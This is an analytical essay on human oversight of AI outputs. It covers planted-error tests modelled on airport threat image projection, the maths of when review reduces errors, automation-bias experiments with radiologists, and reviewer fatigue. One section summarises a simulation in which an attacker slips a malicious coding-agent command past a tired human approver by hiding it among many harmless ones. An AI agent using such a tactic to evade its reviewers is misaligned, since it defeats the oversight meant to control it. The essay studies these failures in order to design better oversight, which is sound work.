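Airports test their screeners with threat image projection, which inserts fake images of guns, knives and bombs into X-ray images of real luggage. *A Reference Architecture for Plausible Threat Image Projection* (2020) dates the method to the 1990s and reports that cargo screening and video surveillance have also adopted it. In June 2000, Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* reported that the method would soon come to American checkpoints, where officials hoped it would make screeners more diligent.

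*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) describes how threat image projection works in practice. The system projects a fictional threat onto the X-ray images of 1 to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns immediately whether it was fictional. If it was, she examines the image again without it. If not, staff search the bag. The system logs every hit and miss. EU rules require more training for screeners whose hit rate falls below a threshold. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) adds that at many airports these screeners may not resume screening until they pass a test.

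This is a precedent only for the method, because the screeners were looking for weapons themselves, whereas the radiologist has to notice when a machine is wrong and may be inclined to trust it.

Buser and colleagues examined whether screeners who do well on fictional threats also find real ones. They had results for 1.2 million fictional threats shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years, and for almost 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through. Screeners with better scores on the fictional threats also did better in the covert tests. A screener one standard deviation above the average had nearly one and a half times the average screener's odds of finding the item. But screeners found only 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for the fictional ones. An airport can therefore use the scores to compare screeners, but a score of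 90% does not mean that a screener would find 90% of real weapons.

One reason is that planted threats can be too obvious. *Test and Evaluation Plan for the Laboratory Validation* (Monichetti and Snyder, 2000) set out how the US Federal Aviation Administration planned to investigate this by comparing fictional and actual threat images in a laboratory. Riz à Porta and colleagues later asked 51 screeners to rate 600 projected images. The screeners judged that 24% contained visible flaws, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, and that 26% showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. About a third had at least one of these problems. Similarly, a clinic that added marks where the tool never puts them would end up testing whether its radiologists can spot a fake.

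Planted errors can also be much more common than real ones, and people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls, with a T on only 10% of screens. When the researchers mixed 50 extra screens containing a T into the 250 ordinary ones and gave feedback on the extra screens, the students found more of the Ts on the ordinary screens, and false alarms stayed rare. A further experiment suggested that the benefit came from making the target seem more common, and not from the feedback alone.

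So planting errors can raise the catch rate that the test is supposed to measure. This helps airports, because they never stop planting and the extra alertness is part of normal work. A clinic that plants errors for only one week will probably overestimate how many its radiologists catch during the rest of the year. Becker and colleagues also found that planting mainly improved detection of targets resembling the planted ones. Radiologists who keep seeing false marks on calcium deposits might get better at rejecting those and no better at finding bleeds the tool has missed, though results from students searching for letters may not apply to doctors reading scans.

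### A planted-error test of AI output

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) applied the method to an AI system that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities. Twelve people with teaching experience first scored 12 videos on their own. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, said how much they agreed, and could revise their own scores. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points. They told participants that the AI could be wrong, but not that they had altered any scores.

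The researchers altered 34 scores to plant errors and kept 26, dropping those where the experts' consensus was unclear or the video alone did not prove the score wrong. The experts disagreed with the planted scores 44% of the time and with correct AI scores 10% of the time. They objected more often to larger errors, rejecting 29% of the planted scores that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off. A tester could therefore raise or lower the catch rate by changing the size of the errors.

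The experts rarely changed their own scores, even when they had noticed that the AI was wrong. This is less worrying than it sounds, because they had already given their own scores and could reject a bad AI score by doing nothing. At the clinic, the tool's mark stays in the report unless the radiologist deletes it, so a test there has to record whether she deletes wrong marks as well as whether she notices them. The AI company Anthropic has run a planted-error test on people approving an AI agent's commands, which recorded both approvals and blocks.

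### How many planted errors are enough

Suppose the clinic wants to show that a radiologist misses fewer than 5% of the tool's errors. If she missed exactly 5%, her chance of catching n planted errors in a row would be 0.95 to the power n, which first falls below 5% at 59 errors, where it is 4.8%. So if she catches 59 out of 59, the clinic can be 95% confident that her miss rate is below 5%. If she misses one, the clinic would need 93 planted errors to support the same claim. To show that she misses fewer than 1%, it would need 299 without a miss.

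This takes time, because if the clinic plants an error in 2% of scans, a radiologist has to read about 2,950 scans to see 59 planted errors. The clinic could finish sooner by pooling the results of several radiologists, but then it might not notice one who misses many errors. The calculation also assumes that the errors are independent and equally hard to spot, and it doesn't cover real errors that differ from the planted ones.

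Airports have a slightly different problem, which is telling good screeners from poor ones. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 projected threats per screener gave scores reliable enough for a first indication. As the average hit rate rose towards and then above 90%, the screeners' scores bunched together, and by the last half-year the same reliability required 189 threats. They recommend a higher standard of reliability where a score affects someone's job. The strictest level they considered needed 357 threats per screener in the first half-year and 728 in the last, more than any screener had seen by then.

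The airport's data had no false override rate. The system counted how many ordinary bags screeners rejected, but screeners rejected many of them for reasons such as oversized bottles of liquid, so the researchers could not tell which rejections were mistakes. An airport can tolerate this gap because a false alarm adds only a few minutes of searching, but a patient may get the wrong diagnosis if a radiologist wrongly overrides the bleed detector.

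### When review reduces errors

Whether review helps depends on three numbers. Call the AI's error rate p, the reviewer's catch rate c and her false override rate f. Out of all decisions, a share p starts out wrong, and p(1 − c) is still wrong after the reviewer has caught what she can. A share 1 − p starts out correct, and she spoils (1 − p)f of it. The error rate after review is therefore

p(1 − c) + (1 − p)f

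and it is lower than p only if

pc > (1 − p)f.

In words, the reviewer has to correct more outputs than she spoils. Suppose she catches half of the wrong outputs and wrongly overrides 3% of the correct ones. This is what happens to 1,000 decisions:

| | AI wrong in 10% of cases | AI wrong in 4% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong before review | 100 | 40 |
| Wrong outputs she corrects | 50 | 20 |
| Correct outputs she spoils | 27 | about 29 |
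| Wrong after review | 77 | about 49 |

With the weaker AI, review removes nearly a quarter of the errors. With the better AI, the same reviewer working just as well increases the total number of errors, because there are fewer errors to catch and more correct outputs to spoil. Review breaks even when the AI's error rate is p = f/(c + f), which is about 5.7% for this reviewer. If the experts in the teaching-video study had overridden every score they disagreed with, their break-even point would have been about 18.5%.

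The example also shows why comparing override rates with error rates can mislead. With the better AI, the reviewer overrides about 49 of 1,000 outputs (4.9%), and the AI is wrong in 4%. An inspector who saw only those two rates might conclude that the reviewer was doing well, although about 29 of her 49 overrides were mistakes.

So far the calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad. Suppose instead an uncaught AI error does five times the harm of a wrong override. At a 4% error rate, the AI alone would do 40 × 5 = 200 units of harm. With the reviewer, the 20 remaining errors do 100 units and her wrong overrides add about 29, for a total of 129. Review now reduces total harm, even though it increases the number of mistakes. In this example, it does so whenever an uncaught error does more than about 1.4 times the harm of a wrong override.

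A clinic would have to be careful with such a ratio because a wrong override can do more harm than a wrong agreement. If the radiologist deletes the tool's correct mark on a bleed, the patient may die, whereas if she accepts a wrong mark on a healthy scan, the patient may have a needless second scan. The clinic should calculate the ratio separately for scans the tool has marked and scans it has not.

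The inequality assumes that there are only two possible answers, so overriding a wrong one always gives the right one. A radiologist choosing among ten diagnoses could see that the tool was wrong and replace its answer with another wrong one. The inequality also assumes that c and f stay fixed when p changes, which is doubtful. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* summarises research in which people found a smaller share of targets when targets were rare, for instance on 2% of trials instead of 50%, but also raised fewer false alarms. A fall in c makes review less useful and a fall in f makes it more useful, so the net effect is hard to predict. The economist Fabrizio Dell'Acqua has modelled a related problem, that reviewers may put in less effort as the AI improves. A clinic that installs a better tool should therefore measure both rates again.

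### The reviewer's time

Review takes time even when it reduces errors. If the reviewer in the example spends three minutes on each decision, 1,000 decisions take her 50 hours. When the AI is wrong in 10% of cases, she prevents a net 23 errors, which works out to a little over two hours per error. When it is wrong in 6%, she still prevents a net of almost two errors, but each takes nearly 28 hours. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm an error does. Spending 28 hours to save a life is clearly worthwhile, but most companies would object to spending that long to fix a typing error.

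*Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports an experiment on checking figures in drafts, in which looking up a figure takes 3 minutes and a missed error loses 10 hours. Under these conditions, checking every line saves time overall if the error rate is above 4.5% (27 minutes divided by 600). The reviewer was an AI model, which almost always checked either everything or nothing and switched close to the break-even point. People might well behave differently.

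Reviewers may also have too little time. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, states the limit as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs, L is the time needed to review each one properly, and C is the reviewers' total time. If the clinic has 200 scans a day and each needs three minutes, a radiologist needs ten hours to read them. If she has only eight, she must either skip 40 scans or cut her reading time to 2.4 minutes per scan, and the catch rate is likely to fall either way. Naito cites evidence that patent examiners get less time for each application when they are promoted. They then search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid.

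Naito also points out that an organisation sees only the errors its reviewers detect. If an overloaded radiologist starts to miss more of the tool's errors, the clinic records fewer errors, and the tool appears to have improved.

Hiring more reviewers helps, but if the work keeps growing by 30% a year, that growth cancels out a doubling of staff in 2.6 years. Naito's argument is theoretical and applies to places where anyone can submit work, such as patent offices, courts and scientific journals. A clinic has more control over its caseload. Companies that use AI agents may be more like patent offices, because an agent can generate requests for approval much faster than a person can read them.

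Some actions leave no time for review. When a security system detects an attack on a company's network, it may have to block the source within seconds. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends that a person decide in advance which actions the system may take by itself, and limit these to actions the company can reverse quickly, such as a block that expires automatically. People then audit a sample of the actions taken. If an action is too urgent for review and hard to undo, the system should not be able to take it.

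### Sending only some cases to a person

If reviewing everything can do harm, an organisation might send the reviewer only the cases where she is likely to help. Suppose the AI with the 4% error rate also reports its confidence. It marks 100 of its 1,000 outputs as uncertain, and 25 of these are wrong. The other 900 contain 15 errors. The reviewer checks only the uncertain outputs, corrects half of the 25 errors and spoils about two correct outputs. About 30 errors remain, compared with 40 if she reviewed nothing and 49 if she reviewed everything, and the review takes 5 hours instead of 50.

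A confidence threshold like this doesn't account for the reviewer's own weaknesses. If a scan is so blurred that neither the tool nor the radiologist can read it, sending it to her achieves little. Methods called learning to defer train the rule on past cases to predict whether the tool or the person is more likely to be right about a new one. Most of these methods treat the person's error rate as fixed, according to *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026). One exception is FALCON, which models an expert who tires. DeCCaF keeps the experts' error rates fixed but limits how many cases each can take and accounts for some mistakes being worse than others.

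Under all such rules, nobody sees the AI's confident mistakes, which are half of the remaining errors in the example. An organisation can check whether the AI's confidence matches its accuracy, which Buscemi and colleagues list as a test, and can also send the reviewer a random sample of confident outputs. Such rules may also cause legal problems in the EU. If the outputs are loan decisions, for example, the 900 that no person reviews are likely to count as solely automated under Article 22 of the GDPR.

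### When reviewers tire

Turan modelled what happens if each request for approval tires the reviewer. The model uses 125 actions that an AI coding agent might take, chosen to include many hard cases, such as changing a project's settings or running a disguised command to delete files. Turan labelled 83 of them as dangerous enough to need approval or blocking. An automatic guard gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100, lets it run if the score is below a threshold, and otherwise sends it to the reviewer.

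The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes until she reaches her capacity, a set number of reviews. After that, each further review lowers her reliability by 2 percentage points, until it reaches a floor of 20%. With a capacity of 25, she is down to 20% by the 65th review. A low threshold means that the guard lets little through by itself but exhausts the reviewer, who then approves dangerous actions. A high threshold keeps her fresh, but the guard lets more dangerous actions run without asking her. The safest setting lies between the two:

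| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to send her | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if she sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

So in this model, escalating every action is less safe than escalating fewer. An attacker could also exploit the reviewer's fatigue by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. With a capacity of 25 and a guard that escalates 88% of routine actions, the attack succeeds 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. If the guard escalates only 26% of routine actions, the attack starts to work only after about 100 harmless actions.

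Turan acknowledges that this is a modelling result, and no human reviewer took part. The shape of the result follows from the assumption that reliability falls with each review, and Turan chose the numbers in the formula without fitting them to data. The simulated reviewer is perfect when fresh, which no real reviewer is. The formula also has no term for rest, so breaks do not restore the reviewer's reliability. The labels are one person's judgement, and when Turan had an AI model label the actions in the roles of three different reviewers, the three sets of labels agreed only moderately on which actions were risky.

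Sending fewer requests may not always be the best remedy. In the model, a reviewer with a capacity of 125 could check every action without tiring, and escalating everything would let nothing dangerous through. An organisation could get closer to that by adding reviewers or giving them breaks. To choose between these remedies, it would need to know how quickly real reviewers tire, which Turan proposes to measure in a study of human reviewers.

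## Experiments on whether reviewers catch AI errors

Turan's simulation relied on assumptions about reviewers' behavior, which experiments with real people can measure. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when a medical AI system that had worked well begins to fail. They call their 48 participants physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students.

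Each participant listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified each as normal or abnormal, with a recommendation from an AI system. The researchers told participants that the system had been right 96% of the time when its developers validated it, but they had edited its recommendations by hand so that its accuracy fell in steps. The AI was correct on nine of the first ten sounds, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the researchers also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as an extra clue that something had broken.

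The participants' accuracy fell from 81% on the first ten sounds to 58% on the last ten. The AI was wrong about all of the last ten, so every correct answer there was an override. Participants therefore caught 58% of its errors, compared with the 50% expected from guessing between the two possible answers. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether it had changed, 18 said they had noticed.

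The participants also lowered accuracy while the AI was working well. On the first ten sounds, the AI made only one mistake, but the participants made almost two on average, so they must have overridden nearly one in ten of its correct recommendations. On the other 30 sounds, they did better than the AI but worse than participants who classified the same sounds unaided.

Schlicker and colleagues suggest two possible standards for successful oversight. The person and the AI together should outperform the AI alone, or they should at least do no worse than the person alone. Their participants did not outperform the AI when it was reliable, and they did worse than people working alone when it was unreliable. If a hospital had an unreliable AI and compared doctors using it only with the AI alone, it would conclude that oversight was working, even though the doctors would have done better without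 it.

### Asking for a judgement first

A common proposal to reduce automation bias is to have reviewers commit to an answer before they see the AI's. They then have to examine the evidence themselves, and can use the AI's output as a check rather than a starting point. Schlicker and colleagues tested this by having half the participants classify each sound unaided, then see the AI's recommendation and keep or change their answer. The other half saw the recommendation first.

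Judging the sounds before seeing the AI's answers did not improve accuracy overall. On the last ten sounds, where the AI was always wrong, participants who judged first got 52% right, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Their unaided answers had not become less accurate as the AI's accuracy fell, so they must have given up correct answers after seeing wrong advice.

The participants' confidence ratings suggest a reason. Those who judged first lost confidence in their own unaided answers faster than they lost trust in the AI. If a doctor believes the AI is right 96% of the time and it keeps disagreeing with her, she may conclude that she is the one making mistakes. Schlicker and colleagues offer this explanation tentatively, since they did not design the experiment to test it.

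In Dong and colleagues' teaching-video experiment, by contrast, experts rarely gave up their first scores, perhaps because they knew the AI could be wrong. The tasks were also very different, so the comparison is only suggestive.

One experiment with 24 people in each group is not enough to reject the method. All participants heard the blocks in the same order, and the mismatched pictures appeared only when the AI was always wrong, so the researchers could not separate the two effects. Judging first could also help doctors keep their diagnostic skills, and it leaves a record of how often the AI changed a correct answer, though it takes more time.

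### Wrong advice and experienced radiologists

The heart-sound study found no effect of professional experience, but *Automation Bias in Mammography*, an earlier study of breast X-rays by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, found one. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. Its suggestions were correct for the first ten, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) gives the number of radiologists at each experience level.

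| Experience | Radiologists | Correct ratings when the AI was right | Correct ratings when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82% | 46% |

The three groups did almost equally well when the AI was right. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but still less than half the time. The AI was right about 28 of the 40 mammograms, so accepting every suggestion would have given 70% correct ratings. The table implies about 62% for the inexperienced radiologists and 71% for the very experienced, so only the most experienced group matched the AI's accuracy.

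These percentages may understate the catch rates, because a radiologist could override a wrong category with another wrong one. The radiologists had a suggestion for every mammogram, so the experiment does not show how well they would have rated the same 12 unaided. The 46% is a rough figure because it is based on only five very experienced radiologists.

Other radiology experiments had similar results. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging blood vessels in brain scans. When the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in only 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without the AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without it. In this very small sample, experience seemed to protect readers from being misled by the AI's false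 alarms on this task.

An AI can mislead radiologists as much by missing a cancer as by raising a false alarm. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports an eye-tracking study in which the median share of cancers that radiologists found fell from 71% to 39% when the AI had missed the cancer. They also spent less time looking at those cases. This suggests that some of the errors happened because the AI's output influenced where the radiologists looked, rather than because they examined the cancer and misjudged it, so telling them to trust their own judgement would do little to prevent those errors.

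RSNA suggests safeguards such as displaying the AI's confidence, teaching users how it reasons and making them feel accountable for their decisions, but Dratsch and colleagues did not test these. Training alone may not be enough. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes a trial in which wrong advice from an AI model misled physicians trained in AI literacy.

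### Evidence that seems to confirm the AI

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether reviewers learn from experience that an AI system is unreliable. In the experiment, 105 physicians treated a series of 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI system had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug, then immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

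The labels were meaningless, since patients in both groups had a 70% chance of recovering with the drug and a 20% chance without it. Yet the physicians treated 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and only 56% of the others. At the end, they rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 for "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the rest, when the correct answer for both was 50.

The physicians' own decisions helped to hide the error. At these treatment rates, about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with 48% of the others, because more of them received the drug. A physician who looked only at recoveries would think the AI had been right. To discover the mistake, she would have to compare treated patients across the two groups, and she had treated fewer patients in the group the AI had advised her not to treat.

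The task was artificial because the physicians had no medical history or test results that could have contradicted a label. But the same problem can arise in practice whenever a decision determines what the reviewer sees next, such as when a clinic sends home the patients whose scans its tool has cleared.

### Better AI and less attention

The reviewers described so far failed even though they were apparently trying to do the task well. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* models a reviewer who decides that checking is not worth the effort. In its example, a recruiter judges whether a candidate is good enough, and an AI system gives the candidate a score s between 0 and 1. A correct decision is worth 1 to the recruiter. She can decide from the score alone or investigate, which always reveals the right answer but subtracts C from her payoff.

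Let P be the probability that the candidate is good, given the score. If the recruiter relies on the score, she is right with probability P or 1 − P, whichever is larger. If she investigates, she is certain to be right but ends up with only 1 − C. She therefore investigates only when the score leaves enough doubt:

C < P < 1 − C

How much doubt it leaves depends on the AI's precision, which Dell'Acqua calls a. If half of all candidates are good, then

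P = sᵃ⁻¹ / (sᵃ⁻¹ + (1 − s)ᵃ⁻¹).

Suppose a candidate has a score of 0.8 and an investigation cost of 0.1. If a is 1, the score is worthless and P is 0.5. If a is 2, P is 0.8. In both cases the recruiter investigates and makes no mistake. If a is 3, P is 0.94, so she accepts the candidate without investigating and is wrong about 6% of the time, which means the better AI has led to more errors. As a rises further, the errors disappear again because a perfect AI needs no checking, so the combined accuracy is U-shaped.

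The recruiter in this model acts rationally, because she saves an effort worth 0.1 by accepting a risk worth 0.06. This becomes a problem when someone else bears most of the harm from a mistake, as a patient does when a radiologist misses a bleed. Dell'Acqua suggests that stronger incentives might keep reviewers attentive. He also acknowledges that real investigation is imperfect, which turns the U-shaped curve into a J and makes a very accurate AI better than a worthless one.

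To test the idea, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 applications each for a software engineering post, judging only the candidates' mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's mathematics, so he knew which assessments were correct. He randomly assigned the recruiters to no AI or to one of three systems, and told those with AI how accurate their system was. They practised on 12 applications with feedback before the 32 that counted, and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

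| AI system | Accuracy of the AI alone | Accuracy of recruiters using it | Time per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72% | 20 seconds |
| Weaker | 75% | 75% | 30 seconds |
| Better | 85% | 74% | 19 seconds |
| Almost perfect | over 99% | 85% | 19 seconds |

The recruiters' figures combine the average for the group without AI with Dell'Acqua's estimates of each system's effect, and exclude 19 people who failed an attention check. The figures support his prediction about effort. Recruiters with the weaker AI spent about 50% longer on each application than those with the better one. They also followed its advice less often, about 53% of the time compared with 74%.

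The evidence that the better AI led to worse decisions is much weaker, and it doesn't justify choosing a worse AI system. The difference between 75% and 74% could easily be due to chance. Dell'Acqua also used a ten-point measure that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it. Recruiters with the weaker AI scored higher on that measure, but the difference was only borderline statistically significant.

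The table also shows a result the model does not predict. Recruiters with the better AI would have scored 85% if they had accepted every recommendation, but they scored 74%, losing about 11 points by rejecting good advice after a quick look. Recruiters with the almost perfect AI knew how accurate it was, yet they still scored about 15 points below it. For a company that wants the most accurate decisions, these recruiters' overrides were a bigger problem than their inattention.

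### When the AI does better alone

A much larger set of experiments shows the same pattern. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people and AI together did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two did better alone.

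Combining people with AI tended to produce better results than either alone when the people were better than the AI, but worse results than the AI alone when the AI was better. A plausible explanation is that people who know more than the AI are also better at judging when to ignore it. Combinations also did worse at making decisions than at creating things such as text, and most oversight consists of decisions.

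The experiments in the meta-analysis date from 2020 to mid-2023. AI systems have improved greatly since then, so they probably now outperform humans on more tasks. But the pooled studies measured average performance, often on ordinary cases, so they provide less evidence about oversight meant to prevent a rare disaster. An organisation might accept slightly lower average performance in exchange for that protection.

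Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which physicians worked through written diagnostic cases with or without access to GPT-4, a language model from 2023. Physicians scored 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference well within chance, even though the model alone scored 92%.

Microsoft has since reported a wider gap. Its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, uses an AI model to play a panel of doctors who debate what to ask and which tests to order. Microsoft AI announced the results in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), alongside a paper in *Science*. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), the system found the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians found it in 36% with textbooks and online references, and in 22% without them. On more typical emergency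 cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

These figures suggest that a physician would usually make things worse if she replaced the AI's diagnosis with her own whenever they differed. The AI is wrong in 17 of 100 difficult cases. A reviewer who corrected five of those errors would improve the total only if she changed no more than four of the 83 correct diagnoses. This is a strong argument against routinely letting a generalist overrule such a system on cases like these.

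But none of the reported scores comes from a physician reviewing the AI's diagnosis. Checking an answer can be easier than finding it, so a physician who could solve only a third of the cases herself might still recognise some of the system's mistakes. The physicians in the comparison also worked alone, whereas a hospital would often bring in specialists for a case this hard.

The patients were simulated too. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of the test. The physician or AI read a few sentences about the patient, then questioned a language model that had the full case file. If either ordered a test that the original case did not mention, the model invented a plausible result. Another model graded the final diagnosis.

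Nori and colleagues checked these substitutes. Physicians who reviewed 508 of the case-file model's answers flagged eight as possibly problematic and found none that gave away the diagnosis. The grading model's scores also agreed well with those of human graders. The larger limitation is that the study involved no real patients, so it couldn't measure effects on their health. Because it used difficult cases from a journal, it also couldn't show how often the system would send people with minor complaints for needless tests. Microsoft plans a hospital study with real patients, in which researchers will compare the system's assessments with physicians' independent ones.

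Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports a study in which an OpenAI model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of emergency cases, compared with 55% for physicians. The Public's Radio's *In real world test an AI model did better than ER doctors* notes that the comparison used only text. Doctors in an emergency room can also see and hear the patient.

At least one AI system has performed well on real patients without a specialist checking its results on the spot. Sánchez describes a trial in which an automated system screened 900 people with diabetes for diabetic retinopathy, a form of eye damage. It detected 87% of those who had retinopathy and correctly cleared 91% of those who did not, which met the targets set for US approval. The task is narrow and the next step is simple, since a person who tests positive can see an eye doctor. The result supports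 removing the reviewer from this task, but not from diagnosis in general.

### Differences between the laboratory and practice

AI errors are far more common in experiments than in practice. In the heart-sound study, half the recordings were abnormal, and the AI was wrong about half of all the recordings. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used a set of mammograms in which half the women had cancer, compared with fewer than one in a hundred in real screening. Since rare targets are easier to miss, catch rates measured in experiments may overstate how often a radiologist who sees one serious AI error a month would catch it.

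Other differences work in the opposite direction. A radiologist in a clinic can check earlier scans, call the referring doctor or ask a colleague, while the heart-sound participants had only a recording, its picture and a few facts about the patient. But real reviewers work under time pressure and after long shifts, which would probably lower their catch rate. The experiments alone don't show whether these influences cancel out.

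An experiment that lasts an hour also cannot detect the gradual loss of skill that Bainbridge predicted. Sánchez cites a study of colonoscopy in which doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations before their clinics introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods without a control group, so other changes may have contributed to the drop.

Laboratory results are therefore better for comparing arrangements, such as showing the AI's answer before or after reviewers give their own, than for predicting how many errors a particular clinic will miss. Even the comparisons need confirmation in practice, which a trial can provide by randomly assigning real patients to different arrangements. Unlike in the laboratory, though, the experimenters usually don't know which AI outputs were wrong.

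### The Swedish screening trial

The largest such trial in this field, MASAI, involved about 106,000 women in Sweden's breast screening programme. Gommers and colleagues published its final results in January 2026. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in the programme. In the trial's AI group, a system gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. Most mammograms went to one radiologist, and those with the highest scores went to two.

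Sánchez brings together the results from the trial's separate publications:

| Outcome | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings, a little over one per woman instead of two. They found more cancers without raising more false alarms. The number of cancers that appeared between screenings was no worse. It was slightly lower, but that difference could be due to chance.

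Oversight and performance did not conflict here, partly because many of the second readings had not been needed. Two radiologists used to read every mammogram, though more than 99 in 100 showed no cancer. The risk score let the programme drop most second readings and keep them for the women most likely to benefit. Sending only uncertain cases to a reviewer applies the same principle but leaves the other cases unreviewed, whereas at least one radiologist still read every mammogram in the Swedish programme.

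The AI's mistakes also did relatively little harm. If it gave a healthy woman a high score, the immediate result was an extra reading. If it gave a woman with cancer a low score, she lost the second reading, but the first radiologist could still call her back. The system determined how many radiologists reviewed each case, but they still decided what to do about it. In the recruitment experiment, by contrast, the person and the AI each answered the same question, and the person had to choose between the two answers.

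In a colonoscopy trial of 685 patients that Sánchez reviews, software that pointed out possible growths during the examination raised the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one from 40% to 55%. The doctors still made the decisions and, as with a mammogram, could examine a suspicious spot again before acting.

The Swedish results leave some doubt about the benefit to patients. Screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, but only about 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared before the next screening. The next screening may have found some of the extra cancers anyway, at a later stage. Others may never have caused harm, in which case finding them led to unnecessary treatment. The trial did not measure this kind of overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

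The trial also didn't measure how often radiologists caught the AI's errors. The single reader of a low-scoring mammogram could have been as susceptible to false reassurance as the readers in the eye-tracking study, and the programme would still have done better overall. The trial had no group in which the AI worked alone, so it can't show how much the remaining radiologist contributed. Where only one radiologist reads each scan, removing a reader would leave none, so a hospital in that position should be careful about citing the trial to justify cutting the radiologist's workload.

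## Studies of explanations and interpretable models

In most of the experiments on automation bias, reviewers saw what the AI recommended but not why. Whether showing them the AI's reasons helps them catch its errors depends partly on what those reasons consist of, and people use "interpretability" for three quite different things.

Some models are simple enough to read, so a person can follow the whole calculation from input to output. When a model is too complicated for that, a second program can produce an explanation of its output afterwards, such as a coloured overlay on a scan. Language models can also write out their reasoning before they answer, in a text that researchers call the chain of thought. The same three questions apply to all of them:

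| | Can a person predict the output? | Does it reflect what drove the output? | Does it help a reviewer spot errors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable model | Give her a new case and ask what the model will say | It does by design, because she is reading the model itself | Compare catch rates with the formula shown and hidden |
| Explanation produced afterwards | Show her some explained cases, then ask about a new one | Change whatever the explanation points to and see whether the output changes | Compare catch rates with and without the explanation |
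| Written reasoning | Hide the final answer and ask her to infer it | Reword or remove parts of the reasoning and see whether the answer changes | Compare overseers who read the reasoning with others who see only actions |

An explanation that passes a test of accuracy may still fail a test of usefulness. For example, an overlay might accurately show which patch of a scan the tool reacted to but not help a radiologist decide whether the tool was wrong.

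### Models simple enough to read

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that organisations should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions and stop trying to explain opaque ones. She calls it a myth that interpretable models are necessarily less accurate. Her claim mainly concerns structured data, such as tables where each column records something with an obvious meaning, like a patient's age. She says simple models often do about as well as complex ones on such data when it is properly prepared.

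Suppose the invented clinic wants to predict which patients will miss a follow-up scan, so that a receptionist can phone them. A readable model for this might be a short list of points:

| Fact about the patient | Points |
|---|---|
| Missed an appointment in the past year | +2 |
| Booked more than 30 days ahead | +1 |
| Is under 30 | +1 |
| Has confirmed by text message | −2 |

If s is the total, the model's estimate of the risk is

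1 / (1 + e³⁻ˢ).

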